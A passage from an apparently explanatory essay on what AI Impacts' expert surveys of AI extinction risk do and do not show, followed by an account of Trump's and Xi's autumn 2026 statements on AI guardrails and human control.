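AI Impacts argues that every AI policy already relies on a guess about the future, usually an unstated one. It also points out that people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The survey showed that some were, and that finding hardly depends on whether the true risk is 5% or 0.5%.

Published estimates can also show officials which disagreements affect a decision, as with the councillors and the sea wall. Both the sceptics at 0.12% and the worried experts at 20% should support a £1 billion safeguard against a £1 trillion loss this century, but they would disagree about one that costs £50 billion. The written explanations from the 2026 round also show that optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to prompt new protections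 before one killed a tenth of the population.

A figure such as 0.08% is especially open to the usual charge of false precision, because nobody can check a probability of extinction. People who repeat a single number also soon drop its definition. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The question had also covered permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts concedes that it doesn't know how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. A politician who dislikes the number can easily dismiss it by pointing to the low response rate, the wording or the experts' poor record.

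These surveys are good evidence that serious concern is common among people who know AI well, but weak evidence of how large the risk is. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the answers as rough estimates that need further analysis, a more cautious reading than most headlines give them.

### What leaders said in the autumn of 2026

The Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that on September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". His government was already treating some AI as a security matter. In June it had suspended foreigners' access to two models from the American company Anthropic, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes.

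On October 4, Trump announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen that November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026)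 reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

On November 19, Trump told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

None of these accounts attributes the change to a particular scenario, survey or expert. The change may be smaller than the quotations suggest, because someone can reject the idea that AI will destroy humanity and still want guardrails against AI-assisted cyberattacks. A survey that reports only a probability of extinction gives such a person little to act on.
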